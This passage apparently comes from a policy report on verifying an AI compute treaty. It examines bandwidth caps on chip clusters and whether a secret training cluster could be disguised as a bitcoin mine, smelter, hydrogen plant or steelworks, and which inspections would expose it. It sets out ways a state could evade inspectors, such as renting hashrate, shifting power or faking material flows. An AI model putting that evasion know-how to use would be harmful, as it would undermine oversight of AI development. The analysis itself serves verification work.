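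The margin is therefore much smaller against a determined cheat. Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much data as inference, but the cheat in this example needs only about 150 times as much. Cankaya's 250 bytes per token would immediately exceed the cap, so an honest owner would have to add the formatting outside the capped group.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small working version in 2026. They connected two servers, each with two older Nvidia chips, and measured the traffic between them under different jobs:

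- Training a model of 8 billion parameters produced 2 to 3 gigabytes a second.
- Answering text requests produced about 10 kilobytes a second.
- Generating images peaked at around 700 kilobytes a second, and generating video took less because the chips spent longer on each clip.
- A low-communication training method cut the total data from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but still sent bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

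Every training job stood out against the proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second. At that speed, the trillion-parameter exchange in the table would take 23 days. The result is encouraging, and it removes the worry that pictures and video would break the limit. But the test used only four chips, far fewer than a commercial hall holds, and the attempt to cheat was basic. The measuring software also ran on the servers it was measuring, so a state that controlled those servers could report false numbers. It took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts.

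A physical limit avoids most of this, since nobody has to trust a meter. Scher and Thiergart suggest a network device with a visible switch between slow and full speed, watched by cameras and checked at random visits. They would allow a short period at full speed every 48 hours or so, because loading Llama 3's largest model at 1 megabit a second would take about 75 days. At 400 gigabits a second it would take 16 seconds. Loading sends data only into the group, whereas training also has to send gradients out. Inspectors would also have to rule out hidden radio links, since even the speed of a 5G phone might be enough for some training over slow links, so Scher and Thiergart raise the idea of enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks radio.

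A cap on the links between groups of chips could fail if the groups are too large, even if the cap were otherwise perfect. Cankaya notes that Google's pods of AI chips can contain more than 9,000 processors without using any link between pods, so a whole frontier training run might never cross a capped link. A pod of that size with Google's latest chips would amount to roughly 20,000 H100e. At a third of peak speed, it could perform 10^25 operations in about two and a half weeks. Any rule written in terms of racks or pods would have to limit the computing power inside each one, and firms that want bigger groups for inference would resist that limit.

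Reversing a cap is also easier than verifying it. Scher and Thiergart say this reversibility helps persuade states to join, because a state can restore its network if it leaves the agreement, but they also consider it a weakness for the same reason. Requiring owners to ship the removed switches and transceivers to another site would lengthen the warning time from hours to days or weeks.

A cap applies only to halls that inspectors can enter, so it cannot reveal an undeclared cluster, and it might make a small one more useful. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by practising tasks, and much of the computing is inference that generates the practice attempts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this among the main weaknesses of the method. A state could generate the attempts in a capped and fully declared cloud hall, then send them to a much smaller hidden cluster that calculated the corrections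 to the model. Limits on what leaves the declared hall would slow this down, but text is compact, and the hall must be allowed to send text to serve its users.

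## Could a training cluster pass as a bitcoin mine?

A training cluster could probably pass as a bitcoin mine when seen from outside the fence. A mine can draw as much electricity and give off as much heat, and a liquid-cooled mine can have the same equipment in its yard. But a mine uses machines that cannot train a model, and it produces bitcoin that anyone with an internet connection can count. The owner of a disguised cluster would have to explain why that bitcoin was missing.

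### How mining works

Bitcoin is a currency whose payments go into a public record called the blockchain. Miners add a new block of payments to it about every ten minutes. To add one, a miner has to find a number that gives an unusually small result when hashed, or put through a fixed scrambling function, with the block's contents. The fastest known method is guessing, and a modern mining machine makes about 200 trillion guesses a second. The first miner to succeed collects 3.125 new bitcoin plus the fees on the block's payments. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, bitcoin's software adjusts the difficulty to keep the average near ten minutes per block.

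A single machine might never win, so most miners join a mining pool, which combines their work and shares out the rewards. The pool gives its members an easier version of the same puzzle. Each solution, called a share, takes a certain number of guesses on average, so it is evidence of the member's work. Under the simplest scheme, pay-per-share, the pool pays for each share whether or not the pool itself wins. A miner's daily income for each unit of hashrate then depends only on the puzzle's difficulty, as BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) explains. A monitor can therefore work out, to within the pool's fee, what a mine of a given size should have received on any day.

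Mining chips contain many copies of one circuit, which only computes bitcoin's hash by shuffling and adding whole numbers. Training a model mostly involves multiplying large tables of fractional numbers and moving them in and out of fast memory. A mining chip has no circuits for that multiplication and hardly any memory, and no software update can add them. An owner who switched a mine to AI could keep the land, the power line and perhaps the cooling, but would have to replace every computer.

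An AI chip can do the mining calculation, but very slowly. Judging by similar graphics chips, an H100 might make ten billion guesses a second, about one twenty-thousandth of a mining machine's rate. All the H100s that our 150-megawatt site could power would together mine about as much as four ordinary mining machines, so the cluster could not earn the mine's income when it was not training.

The owner might say that the site mines another currency that suits graphics chips. This would have been more plausible before September 2022, when Ethereum, by far the largest such currency, abandoned mining. The remaining currencies are much too small to justify tens of thousands of AI chips.

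### Why the cover is attractive

A bitcoin mine gives its owner an innocent explanation for most of what a monitor would notice from a distance. Mines draw tens or hundreds of megawatts around the clock, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the size of a load does not by itself identify a site as AI. Miners put up plain sheds wherever power is cheap. *President Biden just shut down a Chinese crypto miner in Wyoming* (Rowe, 2024) reports that Chinese-owned miners are heading to the American South and Midwest because farmland is plentiful and energy is cheap there. Mines also have no customers who need to visit.

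Secrecy is also normal in bitcoin mining, because miners compete for cheap power contracts and hold a currency that thieves want, and some are working around bans or sanctions.

A monitor could check orders for mining machines, since a 150-megawatt mine needs about 40,000 of them. Rowe reports that Chinese firms make 98% of the specialised chips, so if the suspect mine were in Texas or Kazakhstan, customs records should show the machines arriving. If it were in China, the monitor would need the Chinese manufacturers' own sales records.

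### Mines that have openly become AI data centres

Many miners are now openly switching to AI because it pays better. An article from early 2026, reposted by the New Mexico property trade body CARNM, describes several cases. In November 2025 Bitfarms announced that it would convert an 18-megawatt mine in Washington State, after signing a $128 million agreement with a data centre supplier. Its chief executive said that this site, less than 1% of what the company could develop, might produce more net operating income than all its bitcoin mining ever had. According to the investment firm CoinShares, mining companies had announced about $65 billion in AI contracts by October 2025, and AI returned about three times as much per megawatt as mining.

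The switch has since gone further. *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) puts the value of the AI contracts held by one miner, Hut 8, at $26.6 billion by August 2026. Anthropic's Lake Mariner data centre in New York State began as a bitcoin mine owned by TeraWulf. It has more computing power than our whole site could hold, so a mine's grid connection can clearly serve a large AI cluster.

Applied Digital, a former miner once called Applied Blockchain, kept the location of a new site quiet. According to Tom's Hardware's *New AI data center buildout being done in secret location*, the company announced early in 2026 that it had broken ground on a 430-megawatt AI data centre somewhere in the southern United States. Its chief executive said the small town nearby was not ready for national media attention, and promised to name the place by February. The case is weak evidence about hiding from a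 determined government, because the building was new rather than a converted mine and the company itself had announced its size. But searches that start from announcements, as Epoch AI's usually do, can be delayed even when the owner has nothing to hide from a treaty.

A few years ago, new chillers beside a mine's sheds would have been a strong hint of AI. Now they may only mean that the miner has found a tenant. Lawful conversions come with lenders, contracts and press releases, though, so a mine deserves a monitor's attention if it installs the kind of cooling an AI hall uses while its owner still claims to be only mining bitcoin.

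The amount spent is another clue, because a miner could not easily explain it. According to CARNM's article, AI halls need several layers of backup and often denser cooling and power, and converting a mine can cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Bitfarms' agreement works out at about $7 million a megawatt. At that rate, the work at our site would cost about $1.1 billion, on top of roughly $3 billion for servers and networking.

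### What the mine should earn

A monitor who knows a mine's electricity use can estimate its income. If a 300-megawatt mine's machines use 18 joules per trillion guesses (a terahash), dividing 300 million watts by 18 gives about 16.7 million terahashes a second, or 16.7 exahashes a second (EH/s). On a network of 1,000 EH/s, the mine would have 1.7% of the total hashrate. On an average day, it should therefore find about 2.4 of the network's 144 blocks and earn about 7.5 bitcoin, not counting transaction fees.

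Our site is half that size. On 27 November 2026, according to BTC Mining Markets, the network's hashrate was 1,038.6 EH/s and bitcoin cost about $59,900. The site should then earn 3.6 bitcoin a day, or about $79 million a year, with transaction fees adding less than 1%. The next table repeats the sum for machines of different ages, assuming that they use all 150 megawatts. (Fans and pumps would take a few per cent.)

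| Energy per terahash | Hashrate of a 150 MW mine | Bitcoin a day | Income per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 joules | 10.0 EH/s | 4.3 | $72 |
| 18 joules | 8.3 EH/s | 3.6 | $60 |
| 25 joules | 6.0 EH/s | 2.6 | $43 |
| 34 joules (older machines) | 4.4 EH/s | 1.9 | $32 |

The last column is useful even before anyone asks the site to show the bitcoin it has mined. A site that pays $100 per megawatt-hour and runs continuously loses money on every bitcoin it mines, whichever of these machines it uses. A private owner would not accept that for long, but a state might, especially if its electricity is nearly free.

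Buying $3 billion worth of servers would also take about 38 years of the mine's revenue, before paying for any power.

An owner who cannot show any bitcoin will struggle to defend the cover story. But having bitcoin doesn't prove that the site mined it, because a state could buy the coins. Buying 3.6 bitcoin a day costs almost nothing in the end, since the buyer still owns the bitcoin. A monitor should therefore ask to see the pool's payments to the mine as well as the contents of a wallet. Coins bought on an exchange usually have earlier owners, which newly mined coins do not.

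Even genuine pool payments don't show where the guesses were made. Owners can rent hashrate from other miners, and a state with several mines could credit one mine's output to another. The renter receives the bitcoin, so the net cost is only the seller's markup over the coins' value. At a 5% markup, matching our site's expected income would cost about $4 million a year, which is very little compared with the price of the cluster. The income check would catch a careless owner or a private company short of cash, but a government with a budget for the deception could probably pass it.

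### Why the network's total doesn't reveal one missing mine

One could try to detect a fake mine from the hashrate of the whole bitcoin network. The blockchain is public, so anyone can estimate that hashrate from how quickly miners find blocks. If a 300-megawatt mine were fake, the network's hashrate would be 16.7 EH/s lower than if the mine were real.

Chance variation in how many blocks miners find is enough to hide a gap of that size. Miners find blocks at random moments, so a count of 2,016 blocks typically varies by its square root, about 45 blocks or 2.2%. The 300-megawatt mine would have been 1.7% of the network and our site 0.8%, both within that variation. The time between individual blocks varies far more. On 26 November 2026 miners went 98 minutes without finding one, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026). A wait that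 long should happen by chance about three times a year.

Averaging over about 14 months would let a monitor reduce the noise to 0.4%, half of our site's share, but the network itself changes much more than that in 14 months. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) reports that difficulty fell by 20% between October 2025 and June 2026, then recovered most of the loss by October. The fall was equivalent to switching off about 27 sites like ours, and miners who were losing money or moving to AI could account for all of it.

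A more basic problem is that a fake mine that never made a guess causes no drop, and nobody knows how large the network would have been if the mine had been real.

Larger events might show up. CryptoSlate's *Sanctioned nations are secretly mining Bitcoin* reports that Frank Holmes, co-founder of the mining company HIVE, linked a fall in difficulty to military strikes on Iran's power infrastructure and said that disruptions to mining are visible in network data. Because each fortnight's count is noisy, two in a row can easily differ by 3% through luck. To stand out clearly, a sudden shutdown would have to remove around 6% of the network, or more than a gigawatt of efficient machines. A whole country's mines might reach that, but Holmes's explanation remains a guess because miners elsewhere might have switched off in the same fortnight due to hot weather or low prices.

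### Checks that would be harder to pass

Better checks test whether the mining guesses are made at the site. Some appear in proposals for verifying AI agreements, and others are inferred from how mining works.

| Check | Whose help the monitor needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the solutions the mine produced | The owner | Published proposal |
| Audit the owner's accounts | The owner and its banks | Published proposal |
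| Compare pool records with the electricity meter | The pool and the power company | Inference |
| Switch the site off and watch the pool's records | The owner and the pool | Inference |
| Count the machines on site | The host government | Inspections are a published proposal; the count is an inference |
| Compare a country's claimed mining with the world total | The country's government | Inference |

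Scher and Thiergart propose checking the solutions that mining produces. Finding one takes an enormous number of guesses, but anyone can confirm it with a single calculation, so the owner of a computer that is supposed to be mining can prove that the work took place. They rate the method as highly feasible and think it would take less than a year to develop. Baker and colleagues agree that an inspector can confirm mining output quickly and with near-certainty. But they class the method as a supplement, along with financial audits, because they consider such measures too narrow or too easy to get around to rely on alone. Both papers address computers that a state has already declared to the monitors. Neither analyzes a supposed mine with an undeclared cluster inside, where inspectors would need to establish where the guessing took place.

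A pool's records can help with that, because they show how many shares each account sent, minute by minute, and often which machine sent them. The shares give an estimate of the site's hashrate, and dividing its power by that hashrate gives the energy its machines use per terahash. At our site, 150 megawatts and 8.3 EH/s would give 18 joules, which is plausible. If the pool recorded only 2 EH/s, the result would be 75 joules, and no sensible miner would still be running machines that inefficient. The records should also show the same interruptions as the meter, including any hours when the miner shut down because power was expensive.

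A monitor cannot reliably locate a miner through its pool. *Promoting Rigour in Blockchains Energy & Environmental Footprint Research* (2022) notes that anyone can join a pool from anywhere, and criticises studies that placed miners at the pool's own address. *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024) describes searching a public index of internet-connected devices for those using port 3333, which is common in mining. This might confirm that something at a site is mining, but a few hundred real mining machines beside a training cluster would produce the same kind of traffic.

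A supervised shutdown would be a stronger test. The monitor would choose a time, have the owner cut the power to the site, and watch both the meter and the pool. If the site is mining, its shares should stop almost at once. With 40,000 machines each sending a share every ten seconds, the pool would receive about 240,000 a minute, and random variation in that count would be only 0.2%. The whole network would probably not find a block in any given minute, so the test has to use the pool's records, not the blockchain. The test would fail if the owner could simultaneously switch off a second mine that was sending the shares, or if the pool belonged to the state under suspicion. Repeated tests without notice, cutting off one randomly chosen hall at a time, would make coordination much harder.

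The hardest case is a site that actually mines bitcoin with part of its power. Suppose the owner of a 150-megawatt site claims to mine with old machines that use 34 joules per terahash, which should produce 4.4 EH/s. Newer machines that use 18 joules per terahash could produce the same hash rate with 79 megawatts. The other 71 megawatts could run roughly 70,000 to 82,000 H100e of Google's latest chips, and the payments and the pool's records would still match the owner's claim.

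Inspectors could tell a training cluster from a bitcoin mine by counting the machines and reading the model numbers. They would only need to test a sample. If a tenth of the machines were dummies, switching on 50 at random would give a 99.5% chance of finding at least one. But inspectors would need access to every building, because a cluster would more likely be behind a locked door than among the mining racks.

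Comparing a country's claimed hashrate with the world's total is a much cruder check. All countries' claims together cannot exceed the network total, so a state that disguised many clusters as mines might eventually claim too much. The world's miners would use 18.7 gigawatts at 18 joules per terahash and 26 gigawatts at 25. Without a good figure for the average machine's efficiency, the monitor's estimate of their total power is uncertain by more than 7 gigawatts, or nearly 50 sites like ours.

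National figures are no better. *Promoting Rigour* reports that the University of Cambridge's surveys, the usual source for where mining takes place, had located only 32–37% of the world's hashrate. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) instead compiles a database of known mines, on and off the grid. A monitor would do better to compile a similar one and check each site.

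### The mine in Cheyenne

The best-known case of a government treating a bitcoin mine as a security threat did not involve hidden AI. In June 2022, MineOne, whose majority owners were ultimately Chinese nationals, bought 12 acres in Cheyenne, Wyoming, within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which controls Minuteman III nuclear missiles. The power contract allowed for 45 megawatts at first and 75 later, according to *CFIUS Authority and History* (Lower, 2024), a memorandum for Wyoming's legislature.

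A Microsoft data centre next to MineOne's site served the Pentagon. In August 2022, according to The Japan Times, Microsoft's security team warned the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases, that MineOne's site could allow the Chinese to "pursue full-spectrum intelligence collection operations". MineOne had not told CFIUS about the purchase.

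In May 2024, President Biden ordered MineOne to sell the property. The Federal Register's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads by MineOne* (2024) gives two reasons: the site was close to the base, and it held foreign-made equipment that could aid surveillance and espionage. The order gave MineOne 90 days to remove its equipment and 120 days to sell. It also let officials enter the premises, inspect the computers, copy the accounts and interview staff, which is nearly all the access a treaty inspector could want.

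The order itself mentions neither AI nor the electricity grid, and fears about the grid came from other sources. IBTimes' *US Officials Worry Chinese-Owned Bitcoin Mine In Wyoming Could Be Used For* reported that officials worried the owners could use the mine for planned blackouts and cyberattacks. Senator Warren's office (2024) published an exchange from a hearing that July, in which Warren raised the risk to the grid from foreign-owned mines in general. Paul Rosen of the US Treasury would not discuss the Cheyenne deal in detail, but spoke of a "generalized concern" that sophisticated equipment near sensitive sites could be useful for spying.

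The case still shows how a suspicious mine came to a government's attention. A neighbouring business reported it. Bison Blockchain, the local company that was supposed to run the site, then sued MineOne in 2023, alleging that Chinese nationals and temporary workers had taken its place. Baker and colleagues expect that disguising a data centre as another kind of facility would cost more and need more accomplices than building one openly. In this case, two businesses that were not party to any secret produced a good deal of evidence.

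But the president's order came 21 months after Microsoft's warning, even though the site was on American soil and under American law. A cluster could have finished several training runs in that time. A foreign monitor would have fewer powers and might have no friendly neighbour to warn it.

A monitor who could see a site's accounts should also have little trouble telling a mining shed from a hall fit for AI. CleanSpark, an American miner, agreed to buy the Cheyenne site and a second one from MineOne for $18.75 million, or $250,000 for each of their 75 megawatts. Bitfarms' conversion agreement came to more than 20 times as much per megawatt, though the two deals covered different things.

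*US probes Chinese bitcoin-mining machine maker Bitmain over national security concerns* (Wang, 2025) describes a US federal inquiry into whether machines from Bitmain, the largest manufacturer, could allow remote access, espionage or interference with the grid. Bitmain denies that it can control its machines remotely.

### Mines that states already keep secret

Some governments have good reason to hide real bitcoin mines. Neil Barnett's *The Other Bitcoin Boom*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes mining in Transnistria, Donbas and Abkhazia, territories under Russian protection. His sources report that the FSB, Russia's security service, protects a mining centre at the Donetsk Metals Plant. Barnett argues that newly mined coins help Russia evade sanctions and pay for influence abroad because they have no transaction history for investigators to follow. A 2018 American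 indictment alleges that Russian military intelligence officers paid for some of their hacking infrastructure with bitcoin they had mined. Miners in China also had reason to hide after the government banned mining in 2021.

This makes several suspicious signs weaker evidence of a hidden cluster. A site inside a metalworks with armed guards, unnamed owners and no published accounts could really be a bitcoin mine. A sanctioned state might also refuse to hand over pool records because they would expose its coins, so a monitor could not safely treat that refusal as evidence of a cluster.

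A test that revealed nothing about the coins would be easier for such a state to accept. Pools already send miners their work over an ordinary internet connection, so inspectors could bring a computer to the gate, take the pool's place for an hour and send the machines a new puzzle. The test would not involve a wallet or account, and the inspectors would not have to enter the halls. They would need to disconnect the site from the internet during the test, so that a mine elsewhere could not supply the answers, and watch the electricity meter at the same time. No published proposal describes such a test, and a hidden radio or cable link could defeat it. If a site had declared old machines but installed newer, more efficient ones, the test would also not show what else was using power, and inspectors would still have to go in and count the machines.

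## Could it pass as a smelter, a hydrogen plant or a steelworks?

Apart from computing, most lawful sites that draw hundreds of megawatts belong to heavy industry. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants among the steady loads that a data centre could blend in with. But a factory's output is harder to fake than a bitcoin mine's, because a government can buy bitcoin, whereas a 300-megawatt aluminium smelter takes in about 1,200 tonnes of raw material a day and sends out about 500 tonnes of metal. A monitor who knows a site's electricity use can estimate how much it should be making, then look for the ships, trains and lorries that would carry the materials and products. Inspectors call this comparison a material balance.

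### What the electricity should produce

A plant that drew 300 megawatts all year would use 2.6 terawatt-hours. The table shows how much aluminium, hydrogen or melted scrap that electricity would produce, using common industry figures of 14 megawatt-hours per tonne of aluminium, 55 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen, and 450 kilowatt-hours per tonne of scrap melted in an electric arc furnace. Real plants can differ from these figures by 10–20%.

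| Claimed product | Yearly output at 300 MW | Yearly output at our site's 150 MW | Main inputs at 300 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 188,000 tonnes | 94,000 tonnes | 355,000–375,000 tonnes of alumina and 81,000 tonnes of petroleum coke |
| Hydrogen | 48,000 tonnes (131 a day) | 24,000 tonnes | At least 430,000 tonnes of water |
| Steel from scrap | 5.8 million tonnes | 2.9 million tonnes | About 6.4 million tonnes of scrap |

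Alumina is a white powder that refineries make from bauxite ore. The International Aluminium Institute's *Aluminium Carbon Footprint FAQs* gives two tonnes of alumina per tonne of metal, the upper figure in the table. The lower figure is the chemical minimum. Smelters also use carbon anodes, blocks that carry current into the molten bath and burn away there. *2.C.3*, from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, gives 430 kilograms of petroleum coke per tonne of aluminium.

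A working smelter shows how exact such a balance can be. Light Metal Age reports that Alcoa's plant at Massena, New York, can make 130,000 tonnes a year and has a contract for 240 megawatts. At 14 megawatt-hours a tonne, that much power would make 150,000 tonnes a year. The International Aluminium Institute's *Primary Aluminium Smelting Energy Intensity* explains that the industry's energy figures leave out the power used to cast the metal and make anodes, which may account for part of the gap. Alcoa may also have bought more power than it needs. Either way, a monitor shouldn't worry about a smelter that makes 13% less metal than expected, but should visit one that makes only half the expected amount.

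### Long halls and fluoride

In a smelter, direct current runs through a long series of cells. At 400,000 amps, a typical current for a modern plant, each cell makes about three tonnes of metal a day, and a 300-megawatt smelter needs about 170 cells. Spaced six metres apart, the cells fill two parallel halls, each about 500 metres long. An analyst can measure the halls from above and estimate the smelter's maximum output without the owner's cooperation.

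Length alone doesn't identify a smelter. FOX 7 Austin's *Rockdale boom* describes bitcoin mining halls in Texas that are 1,050 feet (320 metres) long. A smelter should also have alumina silos, ducts leading to a fume treatment plant, and a rectifier station to turn the grid's alternating current into direct current.

A smelter's current may be detectable from outside the site. Thick metal busbars carry it down one hall and back along the other, which makes the potline a large electromagnet. If the halls are 80 metres apart, a simple calculation gives a field of about 1.6 microteslas a kilometre away. That is 3% of the Earth's field, and cheap instruments can measure much smaller changes. Some busbar layouts would cancel part of the field, so a monitor would want to test the method at a known smelter first. An owner could hardly fake the field without building much of a real potline's electrical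 system.

Smelters also give off fluoride, because operators add aluminium fluoride to the bath. The European Environment Agency's *2.C.3 Aluminium production* (2019) explains that emissions rise with the amount of excess fluoride, and modern smelters use more of it. Filters catch most of the fumes, but some fluoride escapes and builds up in nearby leaves and grass. An embassy employee could collect leaves from outside the fence. If a supposed smelter had run for a year and the leaves nearby held no more fluoride than leaves elsewhere, I would strongly doubt that it was making aluminium.

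Gas-sensing satellites help much less. The German agency uses an emission factor of 7.3 kilograms of sulphur dioxide per tonne of aluminium and calculates 10.4 from the sulphur in the coke, so a 300-megawatt smelter would emit roughly 1,400 to 2,000 tonnes a year. Satellite catalogues of sulphur dioxide sources mostly start at several thousand tonnes a year, so it would be normal to detect none at a genuine smelter of this size.

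Staff numbers are another check. The Massena smelter employs about 550 people, including contractors. With the same number of workers per megawatt, a smelter using our site's 150 megawatts would employ about 400. TeraWulf expects to have about 95 full-time employees at the 482-megawatt AI data centre it is building in Kentucky, although its tenant will add more. A state could send extra people to a fake smelter every day, but any of them could reveal the deception.

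### Hydrogen and steel

Hydrogen is harder to check than aluminium because it can leave through a pipe. A lorry carrying compressed hydrogen usually holds less than a tonne, so a 300-megawatt plant would need well over a hundred loads a day, and a real plant would more likely pipe its hydrogen to a refinery or fertiliser factory next door. Gas-sensing satellites can't detect hydrogen because, unlike carbon monoxide, it doesn't absorb infrared light.

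The neighbour's records would then be the best evidence. Refineries and fertiliser factories already make hydrogen from natural gas, using about 3.5 tonnes of gas for each tonne of hydrogen. If the neighbour really received 131 tonnes of hydrogen a day, it should either use about 460 tonnes less gas a day or produce more, such as about 740 tonnes of extra ammonia a day. If neither changed, the hydrogen probably doesn't exist. A state that owned both plants could invent the pipeline readings, but it would also have to adjust the gas supplier's accounts.

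The cooling equipment would also look suspicious, because a real electrolyser plant gives off much less heat than a cluster that uses the same amount of power.

A steelworks is a very poor disguise. Melting a tonne of scrap takes about a thirtieth of the electricity needed to make a tonne of aluminium, so freight traffic for the same power draw would be about 30 times heavier. At 300 megawatts, a steelworks would receive about 17,600 tonnes of scrap a day and send out 16,000 tonnes of steel, or about 176 loads in and 160 out in 100-tonne rail wagons. Scrap usually lies in open yards, where satellites can see the piles grow and shrink.

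A real steelworks also uses electricity to roll the steel. If that brought the total to 700 kilowatt-hours a tonne, the implied output would still be 3.75 million tonnes a year. The owner would also have to imitate an arc furnace's sharp power swings.

### Which flows a state could fake

How much a material balance proves depends on who controls the records. The costs below are rough judgements for our 150-megawatt site.

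| Flow | How a monitor could observe it | Who could fake it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alumina and coke coming in | Ship movements, rail traffic, foreign exporters' records | A state with a real smelter that can use the material | Extra freight |
| Aluminium going out | Ingot stacks, lorries, buyers' records | Anyone able to buy metal elsewhere and resell it | Perhaps $5–10 million a year |
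| Fluoride and magnetic field | Leaf samples and instruments outside the fence | Almost nobody without working cells | Much of the price of a smelter |
| Hydrogen going out | Pipeline meters, the neighbour's gas use and output | A state that owns the neighbouring plant | Little, if it also controls the gas records |
| Scrap in and steel out | Open scrap yards, counts of rail wagons | An owner with a real steelworks nearby | Handling about 8,000 tonnes a day each way |

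A state that can spend $3 billion on a cluster's servers and networking could afford most of these. The number of outsiders who handle the goods is a harder problem. If the alumina comes from abroad, the exporter and the shipping line have their own records and no reason to support the cover story. A country that mines bauxite, refines it and smelts the metal at home can keep the whole chain out of foreign records.

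National statistics can expose a fake smelter only in a small country. *Aluminum Climate Impact 2025* (Hasanbeigi and Springer, 2025) puts China's 2024 production at about 43 million tonnes, or 59% of the world total. The 94,000 tonnes that our site should make would be 0.2% of China's production. Iceland, by contrast, makes about 800,000 tonnes a year and has to import all its alumina. A fake Icelandic smelter of that size would leave a gap of more than a tenth between the country's claimed output and its metal exports. To close the gap, the government would have to secretly import aluminium and re-export it as its own.

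### A computing hall beside a working plant

A real smelter with a secret AI hall on its grounds would be harder to detect, because the fluoride, trains and workers would all be genuine. The monitor would have to notice that the site used too much electricity for the metal it made.

The cluster would be easy to detect at a smelter of moderate size. If our 150-megawatt cluster stood beside a 300-megawatt smelter, the site would use 21 megawatt-hours for every tonne of aluminium, far more than any sensible owner would accept. But the largest smelters make over a million tonnes a year and draw about 1,600 megawatts. Adding the cluster there would raise the figure from 14 to 15.3 megawatt-hours a tonne, still below the 16.2 that Massena's contract implies. A monitor who knew only the site's total electricity use and metal sales would see nothing wrong.

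Inspectors could settle the question by measuring the potline separately. All its power passes through the rectifiers, and the current through the cells determines how much metal they can make. An inspector who read the current and counted the working cells could calculate both the output and the power the potline needed. Any electricity the site used beyond that would have to go to casting, anode baking and other equipment the inspector could visit. The readings would disclose much less about the business than its accounts would, though the owner might still object that they reveal commercial secrets.

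Baker and colleagues describe another check, borrowed from nuclear inspections, in which inspectors verify a facility's design, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. They propose it for declared AI data centres, but it would work equally well for a smelter's extension. It would be less useful at an old industrial site with decades of undocumented alterations. Inspecting the substation's wiring would probably work better there, because a 150-megawatt hall needs large cables wherever the owner puts it.

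The owner could also shut down part of the smelter and give its power to the cluster. Total electricity use would stay the same, but the metal output would fall and some of the cells would go cold. Thermal images might show that half a potline had stopped. If the owner kept reporting full production, it would have to get the missing metal elsewhere.

### Closed smelters

A closed smelter is an attractive site for an AI data centre because it already has a grid connection, the most difficult part to get. Companies are openly converting several smelters, so monitors can see what a conversion involves.

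The reason is mostly the price of electricity. 凤凰网's *美国制造业最大对手，出现了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, cites an estimate that a new American smelter needs electricity at about $40 a megawatt-hour for decades to compete. A data centre can still operate normally at about $115. According to Bloomberg's *Alcoa Is Close to a Deal to Sell Smelter Site* (2026), Alcoa has been trying to sell ten former smelter sites in the United States. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) describes plans to convert a former uranium enrichment plant as well.

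Rockdale, Texas, went through the whole change in 18 years. Alcoa closed its smelter there in 2008, with the loss of nearly 1,000 jobs (Texas Tribune, *Texas Republicans want to make the state the center of the cryptocurrency*, 2021). Bitmain, the Chinese maker of mining machines, planned to turn the smelter itself into the world's largest bitcoin mine (Tully, *Meet the 'King of Bitcoin Mining'*, 2022), but by January 2019 the project was down to five employees (Texas Public Radio, 2019). Another company, Whinstone, then built new mining halls nearby, which are the ones in SatVu's thermal picture.

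The site's power connection has now attracted AI companies. Bitcoin Magazine reports that the mine's owner, Riot, bought the land it had been leasing, which has a 700-megawatt grid connection, a dedicated water supply and fibre. In August 2026 Riot Platforms (2026) announced a 20-year lease of 191 megawatts to an unnamed "leading frontier AI lab". The Block's *Riot Platforms stock jumps 25% after-hours on $9.1 billion AI deal* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the tenant is Anthropic.

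Public descriptions of the site were unreliable even though nobody was hiding it. Green and Kazi (2022) wrote in *Cryptocurrency in Texas*, an article published by the state's Comptroller, that the mine occupied the old Alcoa plant, which they called a steel plant. Local reporters who visited described new buildings near an aluminium smelter. A monitor comparing documents with satellite images should expect honest mistakes like these.

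TeraWulf is building an AI data centre for Anthropic at Hawesville, Kentucky, on the site of a smelter that closed in 2022. The smelter could make 252,000 tons of aluminium a year, according to Okdiario's *Not even 50% tariffs can save aluminum* (2026). Making that much would take about 400 megawatts. The data centre will draw up to 482 megawatts through the smelter's existing transmission lines, with upgrades where necessary. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the data centre's first capacity should come online in the second half of 2027 and the rest in 2028.

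If a government did the same thing secretly and announced that the smelter had reopened, the electricity use would look about right, but the spending, deliveries and staffing would not. TeraWulf estimates that the buildings and site works will cost $3.5–4.0 billion and the computing equipment about $10 billion, and that construction will need 800 to 1,000 full-time workers. The site would receive large shipments of servers and no alumina, and it would employ far fewer people than the 600 or more who lost their jobs when the real smelter closed. Former smelter workers living nearby would notice that they had not been rehired.

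The local utility would also notice when a customer as large as a smelter stopped or started using power. TeraWulf estimates that Big Rivers, which supplies Hawesville, has lost about $40 million in transmission revenue since the smelter closed. Big Rivers' answers to regulators are public. In a state trying to cheat, a utility's answers would probably be secret, but an insider could still leak them.

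A monitor should also check how much of an old grid connection the claimed business could use. Alcoa's other Massena smelter, Massena East, closed in 2014 and has housed bitcoin machines since 2018. 凤凰网 reports that the closure removed 84,000 tonnes of annual capacity, which needs about 134 megawatts, and that the site can now draw up to 435 megawatts. A smelter restarted at its old capacity would therefore leave about 300 megawatts unused, enough for two clusters like ours.

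A reopened smelter would be a strange cover story in the United States, where smelters keep closing. The planned smelter in Oklahoma would be the country's first new one since 1980, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Awardee to Build First American Aluminum Smelter Since 1980* (2026). In China, where the industry is much larger, one more smelter would attract far less attention.

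### Is an ordinary industrial building the easy route?

Teague and colleagues judge that an ordinary industrial building would be the easiest disguise, but they have not tested this. They argue that its deliveries and staff would be unremarkable, and that its construction would be much less visible than a fleet of cable-laying ships. However, they accept that such a site may be easier to detect once it exists.

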